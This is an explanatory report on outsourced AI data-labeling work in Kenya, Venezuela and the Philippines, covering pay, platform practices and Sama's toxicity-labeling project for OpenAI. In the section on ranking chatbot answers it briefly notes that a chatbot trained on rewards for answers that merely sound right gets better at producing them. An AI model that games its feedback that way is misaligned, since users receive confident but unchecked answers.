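# Data labeling for AI in Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines

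## What data labelers do and who hires them

Data labeling means attaching tags, outlines, categories or ratings to data so that engineers can use it to train or test an AI model. Many researchers call this work data annotation. *Making Data Work Count* (2023), an ethnography of two annotation centers in India, also includes cleaning, comparing and verifying data under that term. Self-driving cars, voice assistants, shopping sites and chatbots depend on labeled data. Technology companies buy much of this work from people in poorer countries, including Kenya, Venezuela and the Philippines.

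### Three examples

To label a few seconds of video from a car driving through a city, a labeler goes through it frame by frame and outlines every pedestrian, cyclist and vehicle. Dzieza interviewed a Nairobi graduate, called Joe in *AI Is a Lot of Work* (2023), who spent eight hours on one such clip and earned about $10. With enough labeled examples, a model can learn to recognize people on streets that nobody has labeled, but it performs badly on whatever the examples leave out. Uber had programmed its test car to avoid pedestrians and cyclists, but in 2018 the car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across the road and so did not fit clearly into either category.

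Some text labeling consists of sorting passages into categories. A labeler might read a description of an assault and choose a category from the client's list, such as violence, hate speech or neither. With enough labeled passages, a company can train a toxicity classifier, a model that detects violent, hateful or sexual text, and then run it on a chatbot's output. Kenyans employed by the outsourcing firm Sama did this kind of work for OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT.

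Data labeling is different from content moderation, though people often confuse the two. Content moderators review users' posts on a social platform and decide which to remove, while labelers' decisions go into a dataset. Both jobs can involve equally disturbing material, and some firms and workers have done both. The jobs are also connected because automated moderation filters learn from labeled examples, as Du and Okolo (2025) note in *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South*.

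Ranking chatbot answers is a newer job. Anna, a labeler in Texas whom Dzieza interviewed, spent her days talking to Sparrow, a Google DeepMind chatbot. Sparrow gave two answers to each message, and she chose the better one and explained why. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model to predict which answer a person would prefer, and that model ranks answers automatically while the chatbot trains. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, and it accounts for much of a chatbot's manner, such as its conversational tone and polite refusal of dangerous requests. It doesn't give the chatbot a way to check facts, so if labelers reward answers that merely sound right, the chatbot will get better at producing them. Even careful raters disagree: when OpenAI researchers judged summaries of texts in an early experiment, they agreed only 60 percent of the time on whether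 a summary was good.

### Two ways of hiring

Outsourcing firms employ labelers in an office and sell their labor to clients under contract, as Sama did in Nairobi. Grace, as Arends calls her in *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* (2026), worked there on Meta's AI products until April 2026. She checked in with a biometric scan at 10 p.m., logged on to Sama's attendance software and worked until 6 a.m. in Meta's own tools, which recorded her productivity and her bathroom breaks. She earned 30,000 Kenyan shillings a month before tax, about $230. *Whose AI Dream?* (2022) describes a rise in such firms after a period when clients relied on freelancers they found through websites.

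A labeling platform is a website where people sign up from home, work as independent contractors and earn money by the task. The best known is Remotasks, which the American company Scale AI set up in 2017. Appen, an older company, is harder to classify. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a study by Silva that the Dutch research center SOMO published in March 2026, lists it with the outsourcing firms, but the labelers who have described working for Appen knew it as a website with a task queue.

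A Kenyan student who began on Remotasks told Fairwork (2025), a research project in Oxford and Berlin that rates work platforms, that online work had let him earn money around his studies. But this flexible work came without a salary to fall back on when the tasks ran out.

### How a labeling platform works

Joining is easy. Dzieza signed up for Remotasks by entering his computer's specifications, internet speed and contact details. Before he could see any paid work, he had to take an unpaid course and pass a test, in his case on labeling clothes in social-media photos, which he kept failing. A photograph of a dress counted as a dress, and a shirt's reflection in a mirror counted as a shirt, because a model's only input is pixels, and these are the same for a shirt and its reflection. The full instructions ran to 43 printed pages.

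Labelers who pass get access to a queue of tasks. For *How the AI Industry Profits from Catastrophe* (2022), MIT Technology Review reporters watched Oskarina Fuentes Anaya, a Venezuelan living in Colombia, at work. Her list from Appen showed each task's title, a code in place of the client's name, the number of units and the price per unit, usually a few cents. Appen sends people different tasks based on factors including their location, speed and proficiency. Good tasks disappear within seconds, so Fuentes kept a browser alarm on, loud enough to wake her at night.

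Scale sometimes has its own software label the client's data first, and the labeler corrects the draft. At other times, the labeler starts from scratch. A second labeler normally reviews the work, and speed and accuracy both affect pay. If a labeler leaves a task idle for too long, a timer returns it to the pool for others to claim.

Labelers can wait weeks to receive their earnings. Appen would not release Fuentes's earnings until they reached $10, and in some weeks she made only $6 to $8. Payment takes longer when it passes through more companies. In *Data Work in Egypt* (Raymond, Neveux et al., 2025), an Egyptian labeler said that payment for work on Microsoft's labeling platform went first to another platform, Clickworker, which held it for 39 days before sending it to PayPal. It reached the labeler's card at the start of the following month.

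A platform can also close the account, and the labeler then loses any money still in it. Appen suspended Fuentes for "dishonest answers", admitted on appeal that this was an administrative error, and still took months to let her back in. A Peruvian labeler whom Fairwork calls Alejandra lost her access in September 2024, the morning after she had earned $30 in a day, the most her account allowed. Four months later she still had no explanation. Platforms do have to deal with cheating. Appen complained of people who disguise their location to get the rates of richer countries, and Kenyan labelers told Dzieza that they did this with rented proxy servers and fake identity documents. Such cheating may justify closing some accounts, but it does not explain why an honest labeler should wait months for an answer.

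Amazon Mechanical Turk, which opened in 2005, is an open marketplace where requesters post tasks themselves and set the price. Remotasks and Appen act as intermediaries between clients and labelers, training and testing the labelers and checking their work. Around 2017, carmakers began asking for accuracy of 99 percent or more. Mechanical Turk could not guarantee this, so the specialized platforms took over the work.

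### From client to worker

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together buy data work through at least 30 intermediaries, by Silva's count. The real number is probably higher, because Silva used only public sources. A labeler may not know who the client is, or even who owns the platform. Joe had trained hundreds of people for Remotasks without knowing that it belonged to Scale AI. In 2023, neither company's website mentioned the other. Scale said this was because clients insist on confidentiality.

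The client and the intermediary agree on a price and a deadline, and the intermediary sets the labelers' pay. When workers have gone to court, Google and Meta have replied that they are not the employer. Silva argues that clients still have a great deal of influence over pay, because a single technology company can account for 14 to 48 percent of an intermediary's revenue. Google supplied about 30 percent of Appen's revenue when it ended their contract in 2024, a year after American labelers on the project won a raise from $10 to $14.50 an hour. Google said it wanted to improve efficiency, and the timing alone does not prove otherwise, but an intermediary that depends this much on one client has an obvious reason to keep wages down.

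Responsibility for labelers' safety is even harder to assign. One company may choose the disturbing material and track how fast labelers review it, while another supplies the counselors. At Sama, Meta's software measured Grace's output and Sama offered the counseling. A labeler who fell ill could blame the choice of material, the pace or the quality of the counseling, and each company could say the other was responsible.

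Platforms also defend themselves by saying that their labelers are not employees. Scale told SOMO that people on Remotasks "choose when and how much they work" and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage. Fairwork gave Remotasks neither of its two points for fair pay. Remotasks scored 2 out of 10 overall, compared with 3 for Appen and 0 for Mechanical Turk. Fairwork gives a point only when it finds clear evidence, so a low score can result from missing evidence or from bad practice. Scale called the assessment "overly subjective in key areas".

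Some of the governments that might be expected to settle such disputes are also competing for the work. Kings Korodi, who co-founded an advocacy group for data workers in Nairobi, told Arends that Kenya's government lags on labor protection because it wants outsourcing investment.

Scale looked for its first Remotasks labelers in Kenya and the Philippines. MIT Technology Review attributed the choice to English, existing outsourcing industries and low wages. English helps labelers follow the instructions, which can run to 43 pages, but people could do the work without it. During Venezuela's economic crisis, large numbers of educated people with internet connections joined the platforms, and some, like Fuentes, used Google Translate to read the instructions.

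### How to read a pay figure

Published rates for data labeling range from a few cents to more than $50 an hour, and many cannot be compared without adjustment.

The client's rate is what the client pays the firm or platform, and take-home pay is what the labeler has left after tax. People in the industry told Dzieza that a simple preference between two chatbot answers sold for about $1 in 2023. Anna, who produced such preferences, earned about $14 an hour plus bonuses, so fourteen choices an hour would have covered her basic wage. Anything beyond that went toward reviewers, software, other costs and profit, but outsiders can't work out the margin without knowing how many choices she made in an hour. Grace's $230 a month is closer to take-home pay, but it is a figure before tax. If she worked five eight-hour shifts a week, it comes to about $1.33 an hour.

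When labelers are paid per task, their hourly pay depends on how long each task takes. Joe earned $10 for a clip that took him eight hours, or $1.25 an hour. Someone who already knows the rules and finishes a five-cent task in two minutes earns $1.50 an hour, while someone who has to keep looking them up takes longer and earns less.

Fairwork's 2023 survey of 752 platform workers in 94 countries found that they spent about 26.8 percent of their time on unpaid activities such as looking for tasks and taking tests, according to the trade news site Outsource Accelerator. At that rate, a worker who earns $2 per hour of paid tasks makes $1.46 per hour overall. Earnings also vary from day to day, which averages hide. Alejandra aimed to make $10 to $15 in a day of six to nine hours, but sometimes made $1 or $3.

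Hourly pay and monthly income can each mislead when reported alone. Raymond and colleagues found that Egyptian labelers averaged $1.22 an hour, slightly above the country's average hourly pay of $1.01. But their income from the platforms averaged $58.76 a month, well under half the minimum wage of about $147, partly because they spent only about 12 hours a week on the platforms. Nearly half of them had another job.

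Fairwork surveyed 776 platform workers for its 2025 ratings. Of these, 31.2 percent had at some point gone unpaid and 38 percent had been paid late. The sample included translators and other freelancers, and Fairwork did not design it to be representative, so the percentages do not describe labelers in general.

### How many people do this work

In the World Bank study *Working without Borders* (2023), Datta and Chen estimated that 154 to 435 million people do online gig work of any kind, meaning paid tasks that they find through an internet platform and deliver online. The total includes software developers, designers, translators and bookkeepers. Image tagging and similar small tasks make up one of the study's eight categories. Du and Okolo, writing for the Brookings Institution, misread the World Bank's estimate as 150 to 430 million "data laborers".

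The range is wide because the two figures come from different methods. The lower figure is based on data the researchers gathered from platforms' websites and web traffic, and it excludes China. The upper figure comes from a survey in 17 countries and includes marginal gig workers, whom the World Bank's summary of *Working Without Borders* defines as people who spend less than ten hours a week on gig work and earn less than a quarter of their income from it. Only about 132.5 million counted as main gig workers.

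The estimate is therefore much too broad as a count of labelers, and it also leaves out office employees like Grace. Dzieza found no detailed count of labelers alone. The closest figure was an order of magnitude, "millions", in a Google Research paper.

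## Online labeling platforms in Venezuela and the Philippines

### Venezuela

By 2018 hyperinflation was wiping out Venezuelan salaries, including those of engineers and other professionals. Labeling platforms paid in US dollars, which held their value. Global Voices' *Latin America* (2024) quotes a labeler who earned 50 cents to $1 a task and could make $30 in a day, the usual monthly salary in Venezuela at the time.

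Schmidt (2019), in *Crowdsourced Production of AI Training Data*, interviewed two engineering students and a prospective dentist in Venezuela who worked on a platform called Spare5. They earned $20 to $50 a week, at $1.50 to $2 an hour, but their neighbors considered them fairly well off. Spare5 had recommended most of Schmidt's interviewees because they were unusually successful, so typical earnings were probably lower.

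MIT Technology Review reported that an estimated 200,000 Venezuelans had registered on Spare5 and another platform, Hive Micro, by mid-2018, and that they made up 75 percent of each workforce. Both figures come from Schmidt, who used Alexa, an Amazon tool that tracked where a website's visitors came from. Venezuela supplied about 75 percent of Spare5's labelers throughout 2018. On Hive Micro the share rose from 55 to 75 percent over the year, so it had probably not reached 75 percent by mid-2018. Schmidt inferred the 200,000 from how fast the two platforms were growing and meant it as a minimum.

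Rest of World's *Venezuelan migrants relied on clickwork to survive. Now AI is replacing them*, from 2025, gives the figure of up to 75 percent for "companies like Mighty AI and Scale AI". The figure is correct for Mighty AI, because it owned Spare5, but wrong for Scale AI. In 2018, 31 percent of the labelers on Scale's platform Remotasks came from the Philippines and another 31 percent from India, which leaves at most 38 percent for all other countries combined. Scale didn't start its recruiting drive in Venezuela until 2019. The mistake may come from an earlier MIT Technology Review story, which Futurism's *AI Exploitation* summarizes. That summary lists Scale, Mighty AI, Hive and Playment as companies that hundreds of thousands of Venezuelans had joined, although by Schmidt's count Playment's labelers were all in India.

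### Oskarina Fuentes on Appen

Fuentes, the Appen labeler who kept an alarm on for new tasks, joined the platform while studying oil and gas engineering. She saved $10 to $15 a week from it while writing her master's thesis. She had a job offer, but by the time she graduated the salary no longer covered basic living expenses. In early 2019 she and her husband moved to Colombia with enough money for a week of groceries.

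She worked in call centers there until she was hospitalized with acute diabetes. Appen then became her full-time job. It paid about as much as call center work and let her rest at home. She bought a better laptop so that she could label lidar data, the three-dimensional laser scans that self-driving cars use, and for a while she averaged $70 a week.

Then the tasks began to run out. Uber bought Mighty AI in 2019 and restricted access to Spare5, and the pandemic sent more people online to look for work. Appen's queue, once full around the clock, was often empty. Newcomers found even less work, because Appen sorted accounts into four levels and people had to do well on the lower two, which had almost no tasks left, before they could reach the upper two. Some people bought established accounts on an underground market and risked losing them. Appen told MIT Technology Review that it had since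 dropped the levels and that it paid above the minimum wage.

Fuentes got by on occasional windfalls, once earning $300 in a few hours, and with help from a group of Venezuelans who sent one another links to the tasks in their queues. *Uninvited Protagonists* (Cierpe and Tubaro, 2025) uses the term "networked agency" for how Venezuelan labelers act together. In 2022 Fuentes was still grateful to Appen because, she said, it had never stopped paying, unlike other platforms.

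### Remotasks Plus

Many of Spare5's labelers moved to Scale's platform, Remotasks. Scale had noticed a rise in signups from Venezuela and was recruiting there with referral codes and social-media advertising, mainly for lidar work. In early 2020 it started Remotasks Plus, an invitation-only program, and promised members more training, a minimum hourly wage and bonuses. Scale described the program as a way to help Venezuelans through the crisis.

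Members of Remotasks Plus told MIT Technology Review that the system undercounted their hours. After a few months, Scale stopped paying for any time beyond 60 hours a week. It cut the bonuses at the start of 2021, and in April it closed the program, telling members it had been an experiment, and moved them back to ordinary Remotasks. Many said they never received their last payment. Scale said its records showed no outstanding payments, but one labeler had screenshots of an eight-month dispute that customer service had marked as resolved without paying her.

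Ramses, a labeler in Barquisimeto, Venezuela, told Elliott (2021), a reporter for Rest of World, that his income from Remotasks fell from $200 a week to as little as $20 or $30. He had worked twelve hours a day, seven days a week, so even the $200 came to about $2.40 an hour. He quit and decided to leave the country.

Andrea Paola Hernández, who reported the MIT Technology Review story with Karen Hao, tried Remotasks from Venezuela. In two hours she finished a tutorial and 20 tasks at a penny each and earned 11 cents. A beginner's first two hours are a poor guide to average earnings. Scale said Venezuelans averaged a little more than 90 cents an hour, which is less than half of what Ramses had made at his best.

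### The Philippines

In 2019, Scale set up a local company, Smart Ecosystem Philippines, to run Remotasks, and the platform grew quickly during the pandemic. In Cagayan de Oro, a city on the island of Mindanao, the company placed labelers in at least seven locations, including a narrow five-story building where about 900 worked in shifts. The labelers were freelancers and received no salary, although many worked in offices much like an outsourcing firm's.

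Washington Post reporters interviewed 36 current and former Remotasks labelers for *Behind the AI boom, an army of overseas workers in 'digital sweatshops'* (2023). All but two said the platform had delayed, reduced or canceled payments for tasks they had completed. Former employees estimated that at least 10,000 Filipinos worked on Remotasks. The Post also cited informal government estimates that more than 2 million Filipinos do this kind of crowdwork overall.

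Remotasks paid a labeler called Charisse 30 cents for four hours of work on a task that was supposed to pay $2. She made less than 8 cents an hour, and would have made 50 cents an hour if she had received the full $2. The minimum wage in the Philippines was then $6 to $10 a day, depending on the region, or 75 cents to $1.25 an hour over an eight-hour day. Another labeler, Jackie, expected $50 for three days of work and got $12. Benz had earned more than $150 when Remotasks closed his account, and he never received the money.

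Other reporters found similar rates. In *How AI development fostered a digital 'sweatshop'*, Liljas describes watching a man in Cagayan de Oro draw colored lines along the lanes in 179 images of roads, which took about an hour and paid 50 cents. The Post noted, though, that labelers sometimes earned more than the minimum wage. Marissa Zuniga, who checked other people's labels, told Elliott that she enjoyed the work and that a difficult job of three or four days might pay her $20 to $30, roughly the minimum wage.

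Rappler, a Philippine news site, later gave 341 to 568 pesos as a day's earnings on Scale's work when it reported a lawmaker's questions to the labor department. This is probably a misreading of the Post, because those amounts equal $6 and $10, the range the Post had given for the minimum wage.

Scale told the Post that payment delays and interruptions were "exceedingly rare" and that it kept improving the pay system. The 36 people who spoke to the Post can't represent all 10,000, and those with a grievance may have been more willing to talk. But Scale's claim is hard to reconcile with what the Post saw on Remotasks's internal messaging platform, where supervisors regularly announced late or missing payments, on some projects several times a month.

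Some of the reductions may have been penalties for bad work. Remotasks's terms let it withhold payment for work it considers inaccurate, and labelers said a rejected task could earn as little as 2 percent of the original price. Supervisors sometimes cited inaccuracy or lateness, but not always. Scale said trained specialists reviewed pay disputes, but a former member of its Philippine staff, who asked the Post to call him Doy, said everyone knew that filing a complaint achieved nothing. Joseph, a labeler who confronted his supervisor about unpaid tasks in 2020, lost access to his account the next day.

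Ten days after the Post's story, Scale AI defended itself in *Scale and Remotasks* (2023). Scale said its economists reviewed pay every quarter against local costs such as rent and healthcare. It also said that nearly 75 percent of the more than 5,000 Remotasks labelers it surveyed rated their experience 4 or 5 out of 5. Many labelers may well have been satisfied, particularly those who wanted flexible extra income. But if Scale surveyed only people with open accounts, it missed people like Benz, and the statement gives no pay rates to compare with the Post's.

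The Philippine department that regulates the technology industry told the Post that it didn't know how much people earned on such platforms, and officials worried that regulation would stifle a new industry.

### Why pay fell in 2021

Labelers in the Philippines told the Post that they could earn up to $200 a week at first, but that rates plunged in 2021, around the time Remotasks expanded to India and Venezuela. Doy said that pay on some projects fell from $10 a task to less than one cent. The owner of an outsourcing firm that had worked with Scale's Philippine company blamed a "race to the bottom" between countries.

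The dates don't support the idea that opening in India and Venezuela set off the fall in pay. In 2018, according to Schmidt's figures, India already supplied as many of Remotasks's labelers as the Philippines did. Scale was recruiting Venezuelans in 2019, and by early 2021 it was cutting their pay too. By Elliott's account, Ramses had been labeling for more than four years when he quit in 2021, so he would have started around the time Remotasks opened.

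Competition from other countries could still have lowered pay more slowly. An Italian and a Brazilian labeler on Spare5 told Schmidt that their earnings dropped after large numbers of Venezuelans joined, in one case from $100 a week to $50. Pay for some tasks fell from 5 cents to 2 cents, and there were fewer tasks. These are only two people's accounts, but a platform can plausibly pay less when more people are waiting for each task. The pandemic then added labelers in many countries at once, while clients were cutting their budgets.

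Julian Posada, who studied Latin American labelers at the University of Toronto, gave Elliott another explanation. He said platforms pay well while recruiting and lower their rates once they have enough people. His explanation fits the evidence better than the expansion explanation, because pay fell in Venezuela and the Philippines at about the same time. It is also compatible with competition, since a platform can only cut rates if it has plenty of labelers to replace those who leave.

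Scale gave inconsistent explanations of whether pay depended on location. In 2021 it told Elliott that pay depended on factors including location, hours and the complexity of the project, but in 2022 it told MIT Technology Review that it set payments by project and not by geography.

The drop in pay per task from $10 to under a cent is also hard to interpret, because a task can be a long video or a single image. If Scale had started splitting projects into smaller tasks, pay per task would have fallen even if hourly pay stayed the same. The drop in weekly income is better evidence that labelers were worse off, though it could reflect fewer tasks as well as lower rates. To separate the causes, a researcher would need Scale's records of pay for the same kind of work in each country before and after 2021.

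### The withdrawal from Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan

In March 2024 Russell Brandom reported in Rest of World that Remotasks had cut off labelers in Kenya, Nigeria and Pakistan. Gold, a technology journalist, wrote in a summary that it had also blocked new signups in several other countries, including India, Thailand, Vietnam and Poland. Many people found out when they tried to log in and read that Remotasks could not provide service in their location. Scale told Rest of World that it had acted because of "enhanced security protocols" and that an administrative error had caused the lack of notice. In Kenya, *Remotasks users unable to access popular online gig site* (Musau, 2024) reported on an email that gave March 8 as the end of operations.

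Some Kenyans had already lost earnings from Remotasks. Okinyi (2024), who had worked on the platform himself, interviewed other former workers for *Impact of Remotasks' Closure on Kenyan Workers*. In December 2023 AirTM, the digital wallet Remotasks used to pay them, announced that it was investigating their earnings. It later froze accounts, said the money had been improperly obtained and returned it to Remotasks. One man could no longer pay his rent and moved in with a friend. Okinyi is an organizer who wants the money refunded, and he sought out people who had lost earnings, so his interviews can't show how many others did.

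Scale later gave a different reason for the Kenyan closures. In *Gruelling, low-paid human work behind generative AI curtain*, an investigation for the news agency AFP (Rojas, 2025), Scale said it had closed accounts for breaking its rules and had paid for all completed tasks. Both explanations could be true if Scale was trying to stop people from disguising their location or sharing accounts, but individual violations don't explain why it stopped serving whole countries. It is also still unclear what happened to the money that AirTM sent back, because Scale may not have counted that work as valid. The Data Labelers Association, a Nairobi group that former Remotasks labelers joined, was considering legal action in October 2025.

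### Fewer simple tasks

By 2025 Fuentes, then 35 and still in Colombia, was working on five platforms for 5 to 25 cents a task. On Appen she might choose a film's genre, solve a math problem or decide whether an image was AI-generated. In a Rest of World passage reproduced in *Venezuelan AI workers* (2025), she said there were fewer tasks every year and sometimes none for months. She told Rojas that one platform had failed to pay her about $900 for three months of work after it updated its payroll software. She could not name the platform because of a nondisclosure agreement.

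Labelers and researchers told Rest of World that generative AI had made simple tasks scarcer and worse paid. According to a commentary by the Institute for New Economic Thinking, companies now buy fewer simple labels and more specialized evaluation because AI models can produce some of their own training data. Andrew Deck had reported similar worries for Rest of World in 2023, including among call center operators in Manila, but he was writing about outsourced work in general, not pay on Remotasks.

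AI can't fully explain Fuentes's empty queue, however. The queue had started to empty around 2020, when more people joined Appen and before ChatGPT existed. Appen then lost its Google contract in 2024.

Scale also lost clients. Silva recounts that Meta announced in June 2025 that it would buy 49 percent of the company, and that Google, reportedly the source of about a fifth of Scale's revenue, soon said it would leave. A month later, Scale announced that it was cutting 200 employees and 500 contractors. Scale said there was no evidence that Meta's investment had affected labelers' earnings or opportunities.

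### Filipino labelers in 2025

Low pay persisted in the Philippines, according to a 2025 investigation by the news site Equal Times that Silva cites. Filipinos who labeled data through Scale for Google's self-driving car division reported earning less than the minimum wage and having no health insurance or paid leave.

Appen also has an office in Cavite, a province next to Metro Manila, where it employed about 1,400 data workers in 2024. Fairwork (2025) visited the office, surveyed 129 of the workers and interviewed 14. The workers earned 16,223 pesos a month before tax, about $278. Their basic pay of $11.04 a day was above the regional minimum of $9.60, but 57 percent of those surveyed always or mostly worried about covering their living costs.

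Even labelers employed by Appen could run out of paid work. When a client had no tasks, Appen put them on "mandatory time off" without pay. Appen said this usually lasted no more than a week, but Marites, a labeler who had worked there on and off for nearly six years, had sometimes waited months. Some projects required eight hours of recorded activity a day, and the software began counting a labeler as idle after two minutes, so Marites asked colleagues to tap her mouse while she went to the toilet.

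Fairwork gave Appen's office 4 out of 10. Appen made 15 changes during the assessment, including dropping its screen-monitoring software and setting up a monthly staff forum. Nearly half of the workers surveyed had been there for at least three years, but Appen did not introduce permanent contracts, which it called a near-term goal.

### Specialists on Outlier

As chatbots improved, companies needed people who could judge answers in subjects such as biology, programming and less common languages. Scale recruits many of them through another platform, Outlier. Rojas reported that Outlier offered $30 to $50 an hour for work in biology, Malay and Spanish-language coding, while Remotasks paid around one cent for tasks that could take hours. The one-cent figure is an extreme case, but even the average pay in Venezuela, which Scale put at about 90 cents an hour in 2022, was far below Outlier's rates.

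Not every specialist earns the $30 to $50, either. Outlier's 2026 listing *Fluent in Malay?* offers Malay speakers in Malaysia up to $11 an hour, and its *Bring Your Voice to AI Training* offers Telugu speakers in India up to $7.50. Outlier says English speakers in the United States can expect an average of $25. The type of work may explain some of this difference, but Scale has also paid different rates for the same language. In 2023, Business Insider found a listing that offered Spanish writers $18.50 an hour in Spain and up to $25 in the United States.

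On paper, even the lower Outlier rates are several times what Remotasks labelers described. But AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* reports that labelers in Europe described unpaid training and low effective pay on Outlier, and one said they had received nothing. Outlier replied to AlgorithmWatch but did not answer its specific questions about unpaid wages.

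## Sama's Kenyan labelers and their work for OpenAI

Sama, the outsourcing firm that employed Grace, was headquartered in San Francisco, but most of its workers were in Nairobi. It advertised itself as an "ethical AI" company and claimed to have helped lift more than 50,000 people out of poverty. In TheWrap's *He Helped Train ChatGPT*, an OpenAI spokesperson gave Sama's "commitment to good practices" as one reason for hiring it.

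Perrigo (2023) reported in Time magazine on January 18, 2023, that Sama's labelers had taken home less than $2 an hour for reading descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence for OpenAI. He told the Columbia Journalism Review in *Q&A* (2023) that he had learned of OpenAI's involvement after publishing his 2022 report on Sama's Facebook moderators.

Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal Sama and OpenAI documents, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project and stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs. The documents are good evidence of what OpenAI paid and what the labelers earned. Four employees can't represent everyone on the project, but other workers have since described it under their own names. Sama is the only firm known to have done this work for ChatGPT, so outsiders can't tell whether its conditions were typical.

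### The toxicity classifier

GPT-3, the model that preceded ChatGPT, was trained on hundreds of billions of words from the internet and sometimes produced violent, sexist or racist text. Nobody could clean that much text by hand, so OpenAI wanted a toxicity classifier to screen a chatbot's output and remove toxic text from the training data of later models. OpenAI confirmed to Time that the Kenyans' work contributed to both.

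*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) explains how OpenAI built such a classifier. The paper, published about five months after Sama's last delivery, does not name the firms that supplied labels, so it is unclear how many of the labels came from Nairobi. The classifier covered sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm and harassment, and some categories had levels of severity. A labeler who read a violent passage, for example, had to decide whether it was a neutral description, a threat or extremely graphic.

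Harmful text is rare in user prompts. Only 0.04 percent of those OpenAI sampled involved self-harm, so labelers who read prompts at random would find very few examples. OpenAI therefore ran an early version of the classifier over a large sample of customers' text. It sent labelers some random passages, some that the classifier had scored as probably harmful and some with the least certain scores. In a test, about 40 percent of the passages chosen this way were harmful, compared with 3.4 percent of random ones. This made labeling much more efficient, but labelers also read about twelve times as much harmful text for the same number of passages.

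OpenAI's models wrote some of the passages. Markov and colleagues used GPT-3 to generate examples for categories where they had too few, such as self-harm. Karen Hao, who interviewed the Kenyan labelers, said in Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Secrets are Revealed in Empire of AI* that the labelers had to read AI-generated text as well as material from the internet.

OpenAI's staff checked samples of the labels and met with labelers to discuss unclear cases. Perrigo found one such case in the documents, where a Sama labeler had asked how to label a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous. The document contained no reply.

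The labels greatly improved the classifier. Markov and colleagues scored it on how well it found harmful text without false alarms, with 1 as a perfect score. For self-harm, a version trained on public and synthetic examples scored 0.09, and adding 60,000 labeled samples of customers' text raised this to 0.62. Only about 5 percent of the training examples were in languages other than English. In The Wall Street Journal's podcast episode *The Hidden Workforce That Helped Filter Violence and Abuse Out of ChatGPT* (2023), Hao said that ChatGPT's safeguards were weaker in Swahili, the native language of labeler Alex Kairu.

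Companies can now build a classifier without first collecting thousands of labels. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) describes models that read a written policy and label text according to it. But according to Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly*, OpenAI acknowledged that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of labeled examples still do better on complex tasks.

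### Contracts and pay

OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total, and began sending it text in November. Around three dozen workers formed three teams, one each for sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. The Wall Street Journal later reported that there were about 50 workers. OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 per hour of work. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future*, which accompanied a *60 Minutes* broadcast in November 2024, cites documents that show the same rate.

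Most labelers were in the lowest grade. Their basic salary was 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, and they got a monthly bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. Perrigo calculated that they earned at least $1.32 an hour after tax, or up to $1.44 if they exceeded all their targets. Senior labelers, who checked the others' work, could earn up to $2 an hour after tax.

Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but a receptionist in Nairobi was entitled to at least $1.52 an hour at the time. The gap between this and $1.32 after tax may be smaller than it looks, because legal minimums normally apply before tax.

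Sama told Time that workers on the project could earn $1.46 to $3.74 an hour after tax, but it would not say which jobs paid near the top of that range. The Wall Street Journal reported $1.50 to $3.75, a range so close that it probably also came from Sama. Richard Mathenge, who led one of the teams, told TheWrap that he and his colleagues earned about $1 an hour, and sometimes less. He may have left out the bonus, because the junior labelers' basic salary comes to 94 cents an hour over 20 nine-hour shifts.

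Sama also defended its pay, saying in a statement to Quartz Africa that it paid $210 to $323 a month, more than double the minimum wage and well above a living wage. The news site Condia quotes the statement. The junior labelers' $240, including the bonus, falls within that range. But $323 is less than double what a receptionist would earn at $1.52 an hour, so Sama must have been using the minimum for a lower-paid job.

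The claim about a living wage is also doubtful. Cant, Ustek Spilda and colleagues found in *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* that Sama treated its living-wage figure as a guideline and that actual pay could be substantially lower. They did their research a year after the OpenAI project ended, but Sama had told them it was already committed to paying everyone a living wage.

Sama said the $12.50 rate covered infrastructure, benefits and the salaries of quality analysts and team leaders as well as the labelers' $1.32, but it did not publish a breakdown. OpenAI could have asked Sama what the labelers earned, but it told The Wall Street Journal that it had not known how little of the money reached them.

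### Passages per shift

Three employees told Perrigo that they had to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift. Sama said the number was 70. Both figures could be right for different stages of the project. The labelers told The Wall Street Journal that passages were at most two sentences long at first but later ran to five or six paragraphs. Perrigo reported lengths from around 100 words to well over 1,000. At 250 words a minute, a person would need almost 17 hours to read 250 passages of 1,000 words, so the highest quota can only have applied to shorter texts.

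Neither company gave a cost per passage. The table below shows one calculated from the hourly rates in Time, assuming OpenAI paid for the full nine hours and the labeler took home $1.32 an hour.

| Passages per shift | Time per passage | OpenAI paid Sama | Labeler took home |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 (Sama's figure) | 7.7 minutes | $1.61 | 17 cents |
| 150 (labelers' lower figure) | 3.6 minutes | 75 cents | 8 cents |
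| 250 (labelers' higher figure) | 2.2 minutes | 45 cents | 5 cents |

The labeler's share is about 11 percent in every row, so the dispute over quotas matters more for how hard people worked than for how the money was divided.

OpenAI may have paid less per passage than this. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 buys 16,000 hours, or about 49 nine-hour shifts for each of 36 people. Mathenge recalled working nine hours a day, five days a week, and the contracts were supposed to last a year. Either the teams did not work on the project full time throughout, or Sama did not bill OpenAI for every hour.

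OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets. Former Sama workers told CBS News that Sama pushed them to work faster than its clients required, which Sama denies. The workers were describing Sama's projects in general, but their account is consistent with OpenAI's.

### Counseling and responsibility

All four employees Perrigo interviewed said the work had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions of a scene he had read. Kairu told The Wall Street Journal that he had nightmares and asked his brother to stay with him until he fell asleep. Mophat Okinyi, who later documented the closure of Remotasks in Kenya, read sexual content for the project. He withdrew from his wife and stepdaughter, and his wife eventually left him, saying he had changed.

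These accounts are consistent but not entirely independent. Okinyi spoke to both The Wall Street Journal and TheWrap, and some of the people who later gave their names may have been among Perrigo's anonymous sources. No study has measured how many of the project's labelers became ill.

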